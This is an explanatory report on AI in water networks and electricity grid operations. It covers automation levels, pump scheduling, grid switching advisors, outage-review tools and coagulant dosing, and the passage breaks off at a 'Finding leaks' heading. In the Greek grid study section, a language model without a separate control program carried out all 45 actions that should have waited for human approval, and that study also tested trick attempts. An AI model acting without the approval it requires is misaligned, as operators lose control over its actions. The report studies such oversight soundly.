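# AI for infrastructure logistics, reserves and repair without decisions over people

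## What these systems do and how much authority they can have

Essential infrastructure is the equipment, stocks and organisations that supply electricity, water, food, medicine and other services people cannot go long without. It includes power lines, pumping stations, grain stores, medicine warehouses and the crews who repair substations after storms. The United States designates 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, food and agriculture, and public health. Private companies own and run many of the facilities in these sectors, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

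Water and electricity utilities now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, plan which pumps to run, spot leaks and failing bearings, and propose repair schedules. In some uses a person reads the output and decides what to do, while in others the software operates the equipment itself.

### From the sensor to the head office

Operational technology, or OT, is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures something, say the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller, a small computer near the equipment. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the engineers want to hold, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the water level, the sensor measures the change, and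 the loop repeats. The result of one loop can be the set point of another. According to NIST, a cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

Under open-loop control, a pump might run on a timer from midnight to five, whatever the tank level. Under closed-loop control, a float switch might start the pump when the water drops and stop it when the water rises. In manual mode, people do everything.

Operators usually monitor and control equipment remotely. A water company may have pumps across a region, and a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system displays their readings in one control room and carries commands back. Many field devices also run their own programs and can act without instructions from the control room.

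Engineers often describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from 0 (the machinery) to 5 (the company's business network). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other security bodies, lists examples of AI at each layer. The waterworks column below is an illustration.

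| Level | What it contains | At a waterworks | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Tank gauge, pump motor | Supplies the data from which models learn |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers | The unit that starts and stops one pump | A lightweight model that detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | The display for one treatment process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
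| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant-wide software and archives of past readings | Years of pump vibration records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | Purchasing, billing, work orders | Better workflows, analysis of exported data |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The level matters because a program on the billing network cannot open a valve unless someone builds a connection that lets it.

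### From data to action

Most systems in this field follow the same steps. Sensors and records supply data, which a forecasting model uses to estimate what is coming. A program called an optimiser then uses the forecast to search for the plan that scores best on a stated objective while obeying stated constraints. The system presents that plan as a recommendation, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Then equipment moves or a truck leaves the depot, and the result becomes new data. The whole process may take minutes for a pump, but it takes weeks for a district pharmacy that restocks its clinics once a month.

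*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) works through most of this chain with hourly records from a German drinking-water supplier for 2021 to 2025. The data cover pump flow, electricity use, tank volume, customer demand, weather and the electricity market. Forecasting models use them to estimate water demand and electricity prices as ranges of possible values with probabilities, which show how uncertain each forecast is. The optimiser then sets how much electricity to buy for each hour of the next day, which the supplier must commit to by noon, and selects one combination of pumps for each hour, which can still change as actual demand becomes known.

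After each hour the tank obeys a simple balance:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + Q_t - D_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the volume in the tank at the start of the hour, $Q_t$ is the water the pumps add and $D_t$ is the water customers draw. A tank that starts with 4,000 cubic metres, gains 300 and loses 450 holds 3,850 at the end of the hour, and the next choice starts from that volume.

An optimiser's objective is the quantity it is told to minimise or maximise. Here, the program minimises the expected electricity bill, with extra weight on unusually expensive outcomes, plus penalties for rough pump operation and for the risk that the tank or a pump leaves its proper range. Cost alone determines the plan while the tank stays within its normal range. When the level is at risk of entering a critical or emergency range, reliability counts for more than cost.

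People have to use judgement to set those ranges, because the optimiser cannot determine which limits are right. To set the lower limits of the tank, Kley-Holsteg assumes that the inflow stops, for instance because a pump fails, and calculates how much water customers would use before someone could step in. The assumed time is one hour for the normal limit and 45 minutes for the critical one. The calculation uses the average of the worst 5 percent of demand forecasts (statisticians call this the conditional value at risk) rather than the average forecast. A supplier whose repair crew needs three hours would have to keep a larger reserve, which would leave it less freedom to wait for cheap electricity.

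This was a numerical study, with no operators reviewing plans and no real pumps running. At the Hwaseong treatment works in South Korea, the public water company K-water has built a version of the chain into a running plant, but without the human decision. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* page, sensors send readings to the SCADA system, models trained on about three years of data calculate the best control values, and the software then switches equipment such as pumps on or off. The calculations repeat every one to five minutes, according to Shin (2025) in the K-water presentation *Leading Korea's water supply digital transformation*. For chemical dosing, the software first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as muddy water or water with too much algae, and then predicts the dose. Operators used to set the dose from laboratory tests and reference tables,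 and by Shin's account they needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change.

### Five types of software

"AI" covers programs that have little in common. Some apply statistical formulas that engineers have used for decades. Others use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data without a programmer writing out every rule.

A forecasting model estimates a future quantity from past ones, such as a town's water demand for each hour of the next day. It takes no action itself, but its errors affect every plan that depends on it.

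Image-recognition models find and label things in pictures or video. K-water uses one on its security cameras to detect fires and leaking pipes and raise an alarm. The same cameras also flag trespassers, loiterers and workers without a safety helmet, so a system for monitoring equipment can be extended to people without new hardware.

An optimiser does not have to learn anything. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) uses one to schedule pumps in a computer model of the network in Randers, a medium-sized Danish town. The method was better than two more conventional ones at keeping the system within its limits even when the demand forecast was wrong, and its cost was comparable.

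Large language models take a request in ordinary language and generate a reply. Developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can produce different answers. A maintenance department might use one to turn inspectors' notes into a draft list of next week's jobs.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carries them out through other programs. *WaterAdmin* (2026) tested agents that coordinate water distribution on a simulated network with two water sources, three tanks, four pumps and 92 points of demand. Such an agent could run a forecasting program, pass the forecast to an optimiser and send the resulting schedule to the pumps.

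An agent does not necessarily have more authority than other types of software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose this separately from what the agent is able to do. For example, they can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and let a crude one with access only to a calculator run unattended all day. Similarly, a simple forecasting formula that directly controls a circuit breaker has more authority over a power grid than an advanced language model used only for accounting.

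### One pump at five levels of authority

Scales of automation are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment. The car industry has its own scale for automated driving. For infrastructure, five levels are enough to separate the cases that matter. The system can report, recommend, act after approval, act within limits unless someone stops it, or act alone.

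One example is a pump that lifts water from a treatment works to a tank on a hill. At two in the afternoon, the tank is 60 percent full, and the town will use more water in the evening.

A report-only system shows the operator the tank level and a forecast that it will drop below 30 percent by eight o'clock. The operator works out whether and when to start the pump.

A system that recommends adds a plan, such as starting the pump at four and running it for three hours. Such a system is only advisory. It cannot start the pump, and the operator can follow the plan, pick another time or ignore the advice. GridOptions, a tool in the control room of an electricity transmission company, works this way. It gives operators several plans for avoiding overloaded lines, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and leaves the action to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in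 Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of tool in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy".

At the third level, the same plan comes with a button, and when the operator presses it, the software sends the start command. The operator's work changes little, but the software now has a working connection to the pump's controller, and a rule in the program keeps the pump off until someone approves.

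At the fourth level the software starts and stops the pump by itself, provided that the tank stays between 35 and 90 percent and the pump does not start more than four times an hour. The operator sees each action on the screen and can halt it. The big change from the third level is what happens when the operator is busy or asleep. There, the pump stays off. Here, it runs. (Apart from any limits on the software, the equipment may have a safety envelope, a range of settings and rates of change that it may not leave, whatever any software or operator requests. A safety envelope can apply at all five levels.)

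At the fifth level, the software runs the pump and nobody can intervene, either because nobody is watching or because the design has no override, though someone may read the log the next morning.

A float switch works at the fifth level, since it starts a pump without anyone's approval. An engineer can write down in one line what the switch will do in every situation, but nobody can do that for a model trained on three years of plant data. Automatic controllers handle some tasks because people cannot reliably provide the speed or regularity required. Proposals to keep AI advisory therefore make most sense for choices that leave minutes or hours to think, and much less sense for equipment that must disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

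Other scales divide the range differently. Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "approver" is asked for approval only in certain risky situations, and the agent does everything else without it. That is a much weaker check than approving each command, yet a vendor could describe either one as human approval.

It can be hard to tell which level a real plant is at. Shin calls the Hwaseong works fully autonomous, and the American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders visited the plant, reports that AI runs the major treatment processes, from inlet valves to filtration. A Tokyo Metropolitan Government document describes human involvement in the chemical dosing rates as minimal but also lists 25 employees, who work there in shifts. The plant is at the fourth level if those employees watch the dosing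 and can stop it, but closer to the fifth if they mostly look after the machinery. Authority can also differ between functions in one plant. K-water describes its energy management system as suggesting operating plans, while its treatment software acts on its own calculations.

A system's authority can also grow over time. In August 2024 the South Korean company SK ecoplant announced that AI at its water treatment facilities and incinerators, which until then had only suggested operating methods, would choose and carry them out without operators, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners, however, advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

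### Authority over equipment and authority over people

All five levels above concern a pump. A decision over people determines what an identified person or household receives, loses or must do. If a water company's software selects a specific household and orders its disconnection over an unpaid bill, that is a decision over people, even though the only physical action is closing a valve.

A decision about goods or equipment has a distributive effect when it changes who is served and who goes without. For example, a pumping schedule in a dry week might keep the town centre at full pressure and let the pressure fall in an estate on the hill. The people on the hill would get less water, even though the calculation contains no names. *WaterAdmin* simulates this physical effect with a square-root rule. If a neighbourhood's pressure is a quarter of the way from the level at which supply stops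 to full pressure, it receives about half the water it wants. The point at which a distributive effect becomes a decision over people is disputed.

An operator or government can set four limits to get the benefits of these systems without giving them too much authority. Humans make all decisions over people. The systems stay advisory. Staff maintain a manual fallback, a prepared way to run the service without the AI system and, if necessary, without computers. No single system controls many services, because one fault could then stop several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The questions are whether AI is still useful for supplying power, water, food and medicine under these limits, and whether the limits hold in daily use.

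## Advising electricity grid operators

The wires of a power grid store almost no electricity, so power stations must produce what customers use at every moment. Large generators turn in step with one another, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. If it moves too far, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which can turn a shortage into a blackout.

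Companies called transmission system operators run the high-voltage grid from control rooms. Their staff forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and schedule generation to match. They check whether the lines can carry the resulting flows, even after a failure, and correct the plan during the day. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article from the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, Steiner writes that inaccurate weather forecasts, sudden changes at power stations and unusual flows from abroad upset the balance between supply and demand. Swissgrid then pays for control energy, a change in output that suppliers can make at short notice.

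### The single-failure check

A grid needs both enough electricity and lines that can carry it. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may disconnect. Operators therefore check in advance that the grid would keep working if it lost any one component, such as a line or a transformer. Engineers call this the N-1 check, because a grid of N components has to work with one missing.

Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 140 MW from a windy coast to a city. Each carries 70 MW, which is within its limit. If one line trips (disconnects), the other has to carry all 140 MW, which is 40 MW too much. The AI advises the operator to have generators on the coast reduce their output by 40 MW before that happens, and power stations near the city raise theirs by the same amount. The two lines then carry 100 MW between them, and either could carry it alone.

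Control-room software repeats this calculation for every line and every failure on its list, and looks for the worst result:

$$L = \max_{b,\,c} \frac{F_{b,c}}{C_b}$$

Here $F_{b,c}$ is the flow on line $b$ after component $c$ fails, and $C_b$ is that line's limit. In the example, $L$ is 140 percent before the shift and 100 percent after it. In a real grid, the power from a lost line spreads over many routes, so the software has to run a power-flow simulation for each failure.

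All these simulations take time. LF Energy (2026), which promotes open-source software for the energy industry, reports that one joint European security check took longer to calculate than its schedule allowed. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has since made its standard security checks at least ten times faster with a new in-house platform, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

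### How GridOptions builds a plan

Shifting generation is expensive because the grid company has to pay for the change. Rerouting the power is often cheaper. Lines meet in substations on metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins two bars into one junction. Opening the coupler separates the bars, which changes the routes the power takes through the surrounding grid.

An advisory tool can test both kinds of action. The table continues the example, on the assumption that opening a coupler would move 45 MW to a third route with spare capacity.

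| Candidate action | Power left on the two lines | Load on the remaining line if one trips | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 140 MW | 140% | Overload after a failure |
| Shift 20 MW of generation | 120 MW | 120% | Overload after a failure, plus payments |
| Shift 40 MW of generation | 100 MW | 100% | Larger payments, no margin |
| Open the coupler | 95 MW | 95% | Wear on the switch, an unfamiliar grid layout |

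The tool would rule out the first two actions and show the operator the others. If it ranks them by cost, opening the coupler comes first, but an operator who distrusts an ageing switch might choose a more expensive action.

The hard part is the number of combinations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how TenneT and the software company Artelys dealt with this in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations and a sharp rise in requests to connect solar parks. GridOptions considers only switching, and operators use it in the evening to plan the next day. It works as follows:

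1. It loads TenneT's grid model and the forecasts of supply and demand for each hour of the next day.
2. It lists the possible grid layouts and removes the unsuitable ones. No more than three couplers may be open, for example, and no single failure may cut off part of the grid.
3. It calculates the flows for every remaining layout and hour, both with everything working and after each failure. This step uses a fast approximation that ignores voltage differences and losses.
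4. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits for many hours in a row, so that operators do not have to switch constantly.
5. It joins these layouts into plans for the whole day. Each change of layout and each heavily loaded line adds a cost, and the program searches for the cheapest sequence. It repeats the search with different weights, since one operator may care more about spare capacity and another about fewer switching actions.
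6. It groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 varied ones.
7. It runs each of these through the more accurate simulator that the control room already uses.
8. It shows the results hour by hour in a table, which operators can sort and filter. They can open a plan to see the flows after each failure, and then choose one or none.

None of these steps involves machine learning. GridOptions is an optimiser, and its authors count it as AI in the broad sense.

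Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. That would bring a line at 110 percent of its limit back within it, but not a line at 140 percent. The figure comes from real use, but it is the developers' own result, since most of the team work for TenneT or Artelys. They left a detailed analysis over many congested days to a later article. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) repeats the figure without retesting it, and notes that grid companies still make minimal use of this kind of switching.

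The first version used in the control room was also simpler than the full eight-step process. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could safely use it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist of plans. Each day the software applied only the last two of the eight steps to that list, while engineers worked out new candidates separately and reviewed them with operators, perhaps once a month. This made the advice less tailored to the day, but operators already understood the plans they were choosing from.

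### What the menu can leave out

An operator who chooses from a program's list of plans depends on the program to include the good ones. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, tested whether programs do this, using TenneT data for one very congested day. With the grid in its usual layout, the worst single failure would have overloaded a line in 23 of the 24 hours, with loading peaking at 144 percent.

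One study compared two search methods on the same set of layouts. An exact method found every best trade-off between line loading and three measures of how much the plan disturbs normal operation. Some of its plans kept the worst loading to about 80 percent with five layout changes during the day, and others kept it below 100 percent with a single change. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans, produced a varied set, but none of its plans removed all the overloads. An operator who saw only those plans could reasonably have concluded that switching would not solve the problem, and paid to shift generation instead.

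The exact method took less than three minutes, not counting the substantial computation needed to prepare the flows for all the layouts. The study used the fast approximation throughout and treated the forecasts as correct. A plan that passes could still fail on voltage or stability, so it would need further checks before use. Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions.

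Britain's system operator, NESO, compared switching tools from several vendors and found that none could handle heat limits, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. It also judged the user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms. These findings support keeping a person in the decision, since the operator may know about a limit that the program does not check. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) tried to collect that knowledge in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. They showed proposed layouts to operators, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser.

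### Language models and outage requests

Grid operators have to read maintenance requests, alarms and long procedures, and look up figures on several screens. A language model can help by searching the text or turning a question into a request to the right program, while conventional software calculates the power flows.

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) is testing AI advice on planned outages. Before a company takes a line or a power station out of service for maintenance, it sends a request, and ISO staff check the details and assess the effect on the grid. Who loses supply in a planned outage is a separate decision. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the ISO's own account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot of Genie, a tool from the vendor Open Access Technology International (OATI). Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies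 which parts of the grid they affect and recommends next steps, but operators make the final decision. It first retrieves relevant procedures and past requests, and the language model bases its answer on them, which reduces invented answers but does not rule them out.

In July 2025, Latitude Media reported that ISO staff were testing four AI agents one at a time. One searched requests for important keywords, and another looked for similar past outages. The ISO planned to measure success first by the time staff spent on reviews, but it was still working out how long a review took without Genie. *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025) still called the project a pilot at the end of that year.

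Genie was in live use by mid-2026, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which organised the conference panel that the article reports on. The ISO receives more than 500 requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages a day, and reviewing them takes staff about 40 hours. Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work.

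The eight minutes are computing time, so they are not directly comparable with the 40 hours. Reviewers still have to make the decisions, and Khuhro does not say how many of their hours the tool saves. The article also does not say how often Genie misses faulty requests or flags sound ones. When someone asked the panel how to test for missed events, part of the answer was that a person provides a second line of defence. That is true only if reviewers keep checking the requests that Genie did not flag, which automation bias makes less likely. The evidence so far shows that a grid operator can run such a tool every day, but its accuracy is unknown outside the ISO and OATI.

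Two other assistants are at an earlier stage. eGridGPT, from a US national laboratory, uses a language model to help operators and checks its output on a digital twin, a computer model of a particular grid. aLLarMa helps operators interpret alarms by linking each one to related equipment and records. One fault can set off many alarms at once, so a short explanation of what probably failed could save time. Khuhro reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, is exploring whether AI can safely work with alarms and operational data, and is considering options such as models that run inside the utility without an outside connection. None of this gives an error rate measured in a live control room.

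### A control-room assistant on a simulated grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) give error rates in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* for an assistant they built on a model of the Greek transmission grid. An operator might ask it for the highest demand last Tuesday, or for overloaded lines at a certain hour. The language model chooses one of nine approved tools and fills in details such as the date. A separate control program checks the request, runs the tool, and inserts the numbers into the answer, so the language model cannot make them up.

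The researchers wrote 118 tasks and ran each five times, for 590 runs. The tasks included ordinary questions, missing data, broken services and attempts to trick the assistant. The assistant completed 93.7 percent of the runs. On ordinary questions, it chose the right tool with the right details 96.5 percent of the time. Its 11 mistakes on these questions included using the wrong hour, using a neighbouring date, and giving solar output when asked about wind. Such errors are easy to miss because the answers contained real figures from the database. Each figure had a label showing what it was, but an operator in a hurry might not read it.

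The control program allowed only approved tools to run, limited the number of steps per request, required approval for certain actions, and required numbers to come from the tools or the request itself. These rules held in all 590 runs, and in 1,416 runs with four different language models. Without the control program, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval, and only 39 percent of its answers contained supported numbers. This is good evidence for putting the limits in separate software rather than relying on the model to follow instructions.

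The test provides less evidence about human control of the grid. The actions that needed approval were a simulation of line failures and two forecasting runs, so the assistant could not have opened a breaker even with permission. A test program also acted as the operator and approved the proposals automatically. The test therefore showed that the software waits for approval, but not whether a person would notice a bad proposal.

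Mylonas and colleagues also tested the system with the language model replaced by a simple program that matched words in the question to a tool. This version succeeded on 77 percent of the ordinary tasks, against 93 percent for the full system. It could take only one action per request, so it failed the 12 tasks that needed two. It succeeded on 48 of the other 50, about the same rate as the language model achieved in the main test. The fixed wording of many test questions probably helped the simple program, and real operators phrase things less predictably. Even so, a utility that mainly needs simple lookups might do nearly as well with a much simpler program.

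No operators took part, and the system was not live. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to test whether the assistant saves operators time and whether they catch its mistakes. Until then, the assistant's clearest practical advantage is that one question replaces the five to eight steps the same lookup takes on the existing screens.

### Actions that are too fast for advice

Advice can still help when an operator has only a few minutes to act. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes a shift that starts at seven in the morning with two problems forecast. One, expected around nine, has three possible remedies. The other, expected around half past eight, has only one, and the operator must decide within a couple of minutes whether to use it, even though the forecast may be wrong. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*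 (2022) presents a trained AI agent for this kind of situation. When a simulated grid becomes unsafe, the agent searches for switching actions that would fix it, taking single failures into account. It shows the likely results to the operator, who then decides what to do.

A short circuit leaves far less time. When a tree touches a line or lightning strikes it, the current can rise to many times its normal level and damage equipment. A protective relay measures the current and voltage, detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to open, typically within about a tenth of a second. The assistant on the Greek grid model took about two seconds on average to answer one user, and a median of nearly seven when eight people used it at once. The relay would have acted before an operator had an answer to read.

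Automatic load shedding is the other main example. If a large power station fails, the frequency can fall within seconds. Relays at substations then disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, such as starting at 49 Hz on a 50 Hz grid, until the remaining generators can meet demand. Engineers choose the blocks in advance. Waiting for a person to approve each one could black out the whole grid, which is slow to restart.

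Conventional automation suits these jobs because engineers can specify the response in advance, as with the float switch. They can test a relay with recorded or simulated faults to check that it opens the breaker when it should and not during harmless disturbances. Basic protection uses measurements taken at the substation, so it keeps working if the link to the control room fails. A learned model would have to match that reliability before better average results could justify switching to it.

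The case for AI is stronger in control that takes seconds or minutes. Swissgrid's Optimizer predicts how much control energy the grid will need and selects the cheapest offers. It began as an advisory tool, but Steiner writes that operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot that activates the energy itself, while operators regularly check the results. It thus moved from recommending to acting within limits on the previous section's scale, provided that operators can still stop it. Swissgrid's experience shows that advice can fail because following it takes too long. Steiner gives no measurements of cost, errors or frequency, so the article does not show that the autopilot makes better decisions.

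Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operations, including real-time support for operators. Paul (2026), in *Why generative AI is good for grids*, argues that generative models could find unusual ways to isolate faults and reroute power in storms unlike any in the historical data, and that controllers could eventually do this instantly. Paul suggests starting with microgrids, small local grids that can run on their own, and for now wants AI to support operators. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no test results for such a controller.

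Simulations of AI control on electricity grids have had mixed results. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a model of one very cold week in Europe, in which AI control of heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. In thousands of separate simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more of its operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to respond to unexpected ones. A controller that performs well alone may therefore cause problems when it shares a grid with other operators, and a test in a single control room would not reveal them.

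The simulations behind today's advisory tools also cannot settle whether AI should take over protection. The Greek model calculates the grid's steady state, after the flows have settled. The fast approximation in the Dutch study also leaves out the swings in voltage and frequency in the first seconds after a fault, when a relay has to act. Testing AI for that job would require detailed models of those seconds, trials on real protection equipment, and rare faults that the developers had not used for training. Meanwhile, AI can help with fast protection by proposing relay settings days in advance, which engineers can test before installing.

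## Running water networks and treatment works

A water network can store what it supplies, which an electricity grid mostly cannot. A tank on a hill may hold enough water for many hours, so operators often have time to consider an AI recommendation before they act. Water companies use AI mainly to schedule pumps, set chemical doses and find leaks. A poor pump schedule wastes money and a false leak alarm sends a crew to dig up a road unnecessarily, but a wrong dose can make the water unsafe to drink.

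### Scheduling pumps

As in Kley-Holsteg's study of a German supplier, a scheduling program minimises the cost of energy within several constraints:

- Tanks must stay between a minimum and a maximum level.
- Pressure must be high enough to reach customers on hills, but not so high that it bursts pipes.
- Water age, the time since the water left the treatment works, must stay below a limit, because disinfectant decays in storage. This stops the program from simply keeping every tank full.

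Suppose a pump that draws 100 kilowatts has to run for six hours. It uses 600 kilowatt-hours, which cost 180 euros at an evening price of 0.30 euros per kilowatt-hour and 60 euros at a night price of 0.10. Waiting for the night price saves 120 euros, provided the tank stays above its minimum.

Suppose a tank must hold at least 800 cubic metres and holds 1,700 at six in the evening, and electricity gets cheaper at midnight. If the town uses 150 cubic metres an hour, the tank will hold exactly 800 at midnight, so pumping can wait until then. On a hot evening the town uses 180 an hour, so the pump, which adds 200 an hour, has to start before midnight.

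| Plan for the hot evening | Energy cost | Tank at midnight | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours from 6 pm | 180 euros | 1,820 m³ | Yes |
| Six hours from midnight | 60 euros | 620 m³ | No |
| One hour from 6 pm, five from midnight | 80 euros | 820 m³ | Yes |

The program should recommend the third plan, which costs 20 euros more than the second because it keeps the reserve that night.

Utilities keep this reserve because firefighters may suddenly need a lot of water, and because pumps and pipes fail. If the program can trade the reserve against the electricity bill, it will tend to use up the reserve. For example, if the penalty for going below 800 cubic metres were 15 euros, the program would choose the second plan every hot evening, because that plan saves 20 euros. The results might look good for years, since most nights have no fire. To set the right penalty, the utility would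 have to know how likely a large fire is when the tank is low and how much damage the fire would do, but it has little data on either. A fixed minimum is safer. It applies only to the plan, so firefighters can still use the water in a fire.

A short failure can disrupt supply for much longer than it lasts. On 18 July 2026, an instrument failure briefly shut down a treatment works at Tunbridge Wells in south-east England. The works restarted, but storage was low and demand was high. The next day up to 7,000 properties had low pressure, intermittent supply or no water, particularly on higher ground, according to UKNIP's *Thousands of Homes Left Without Water Across Kent After Treatment Works Failure*.

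Field results for pump scheduling come mostly from utilities and their suppliers. Scottish Water tried software from SUEZ that forecasts demand up to 24 hours ahead and helps operators plan. Energy use fell by 10 percent on average, and by 12 percent in the best month, according to Envirotec's *Energy management system boosts utility's energy and environmental efficiency* (2023). The supplier Xylem reports savings of up to 100,000 euros a year in Trier, Germany, in *Climate-neutral drinking-water supply*. Trier also powers its pumps with its own renewable electricity, so scheduling probably accounts for only part of the savings. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests pump scheduling for a six-tank network in Yorkshire, but only in simulation, like the German and Danish studies described earlier.

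Savings depend heavily on local prices. At San Jose Water in California, energy rates rise by as much as 30 percent at peak hours, according to Water Online's *Smarter Pumps, Lower Emissions*. If the evening price in the example were only 30 percent above the night price, waiting would save 18 euros instead of 120.

The program also needs accurate data about the pumps. San Jose Water used to choose pumps using efficiency tests that could be two to five years old. In a four-month British trial of a vibration-based monitor, the site's existing flow meter turned out to overstate flow by up to 40 percent, according to Water Industry Journal's *AI-powered pump monitoring innovation could save energy and costs*. An optimiser using that meter's data would overestimate how much water the pump delivers per unit of electricity.

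### Recommending chemical doses

River water contains clay, algae and other particles that are too fine to settle by themselves. Treatment works add a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump together so that they settle or stick in a filter. Too little coagulant lets through particles that can carry germs and shield them from disinfectant. Too much wastes money and can make the treatment less effective. The right dose changes with the water's temperature, acidity and turbidity (cloudiness).

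An advisory system takes readings of the incoming water, predicts which dose will meet the quality target, and shows that dose to the operator. The operator can check it with a jar test, stirring different doses into samples of the water and comparing the results. The operator then sets the dose, and later readings of the treated water help improve the model.

Those later readings can take a long time to arrive. The full effects of a coagulant dose take hours, and sometimes days, to appear, according to a talk at the WCW26 conference (2026). An impatient operator or a badly designed program may raise the dose again before the first increase has taken effect. Storms also change the turbidity (Janjua and White, 2023), so cloudier water does not necessarily mean that the last dose was wrong. Laboratory checks can add delay. At a treatment works near Grantham in England, a water sample from 11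 January 2025 exceeded the turbidity limit, but nobody analysed it for two days, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025*.

Sensor drift is hard to notice. A sensor drifts when its readings gradually move away from the true value, for instance because dirt builds up on it. If a turbidity sensor starts to read low, the software recommends too little coagulant, and nothing in its calculations looks wrong. Staff have to find the problem by recalibrating the sensor or comparing its readings with a laboratory sample.

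These delays are the main reason a wrong dose is more dangerous than a wasteful pump schedule. Operators can watch a tank level fall for hours and start a pump before the water runs out. Badly treated water may reach homes before any test reveals the problem, and correcting the dose does not fix the water already in the pipes. Software that sets doses therefore needs limits that it cannot change.

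Manual dosing can also fail badly. In November and December 2025, a coagulation failure at the Pembury works left 24,000 customers around Tunbridge Wells without water, including two hospitals and 19 care homes, according to Baker's *Regulator rebukes South East Water bosses over ‘sub-optimal’ treatment works*. The loss of supply and the later boil-water notice affected up to 60,170 people. The Drinking Water Inspectorate called both "foreseeable and preventable" in its *South East Water, Tunbridge Wells investigation conclusion*. The works did not continuously measure the temperature of incoming water, and staff had not done regular jar tests that a legal notice required (Drinking Water Inspectorate, 2026).

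The Water Report quotes the regulator's head, Marcus Rink, as saying staff were "flying blind". Staff set a fixed feed rate by hand, so the concentration changed whenever the flow did. For example, feeding 20 kilograms of coagulant an hour into a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour gives 20 milligrams per litre. If the flow drops to 800, the same feed gives 25. A simple controller that adjusts the feed in proportion to the flow would fix that without AI. The works also needed better measurements, which any dosing model would have needed too.

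Dosing software has more field evidence than pump scheduling. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, reports that its system used 33.7 percent less coagulant in on-site evaluations, compared with savings of at most 10 percent from existing models. Savings depend on how much excess coagulant a works used before, so another works may save much less.

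Advice alone can also save chemicals. A wastewater plant in Wilmington, Delaware, used to add extra disinfectant as a precaution because laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days. A model now uses weather and past results to send operators eight recommendations a day. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that the plant expects to save about 250,000 dollars a year, or 20 percent, and has stayed within its legal limits. At another plant in the same article, operators follow the recommendations nearly 100 percent of the time. That may be because the advice is very good or because of automation bias, and finding out would require testing whether operators reject deliberately wrong recommendations.

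### Finding leaks
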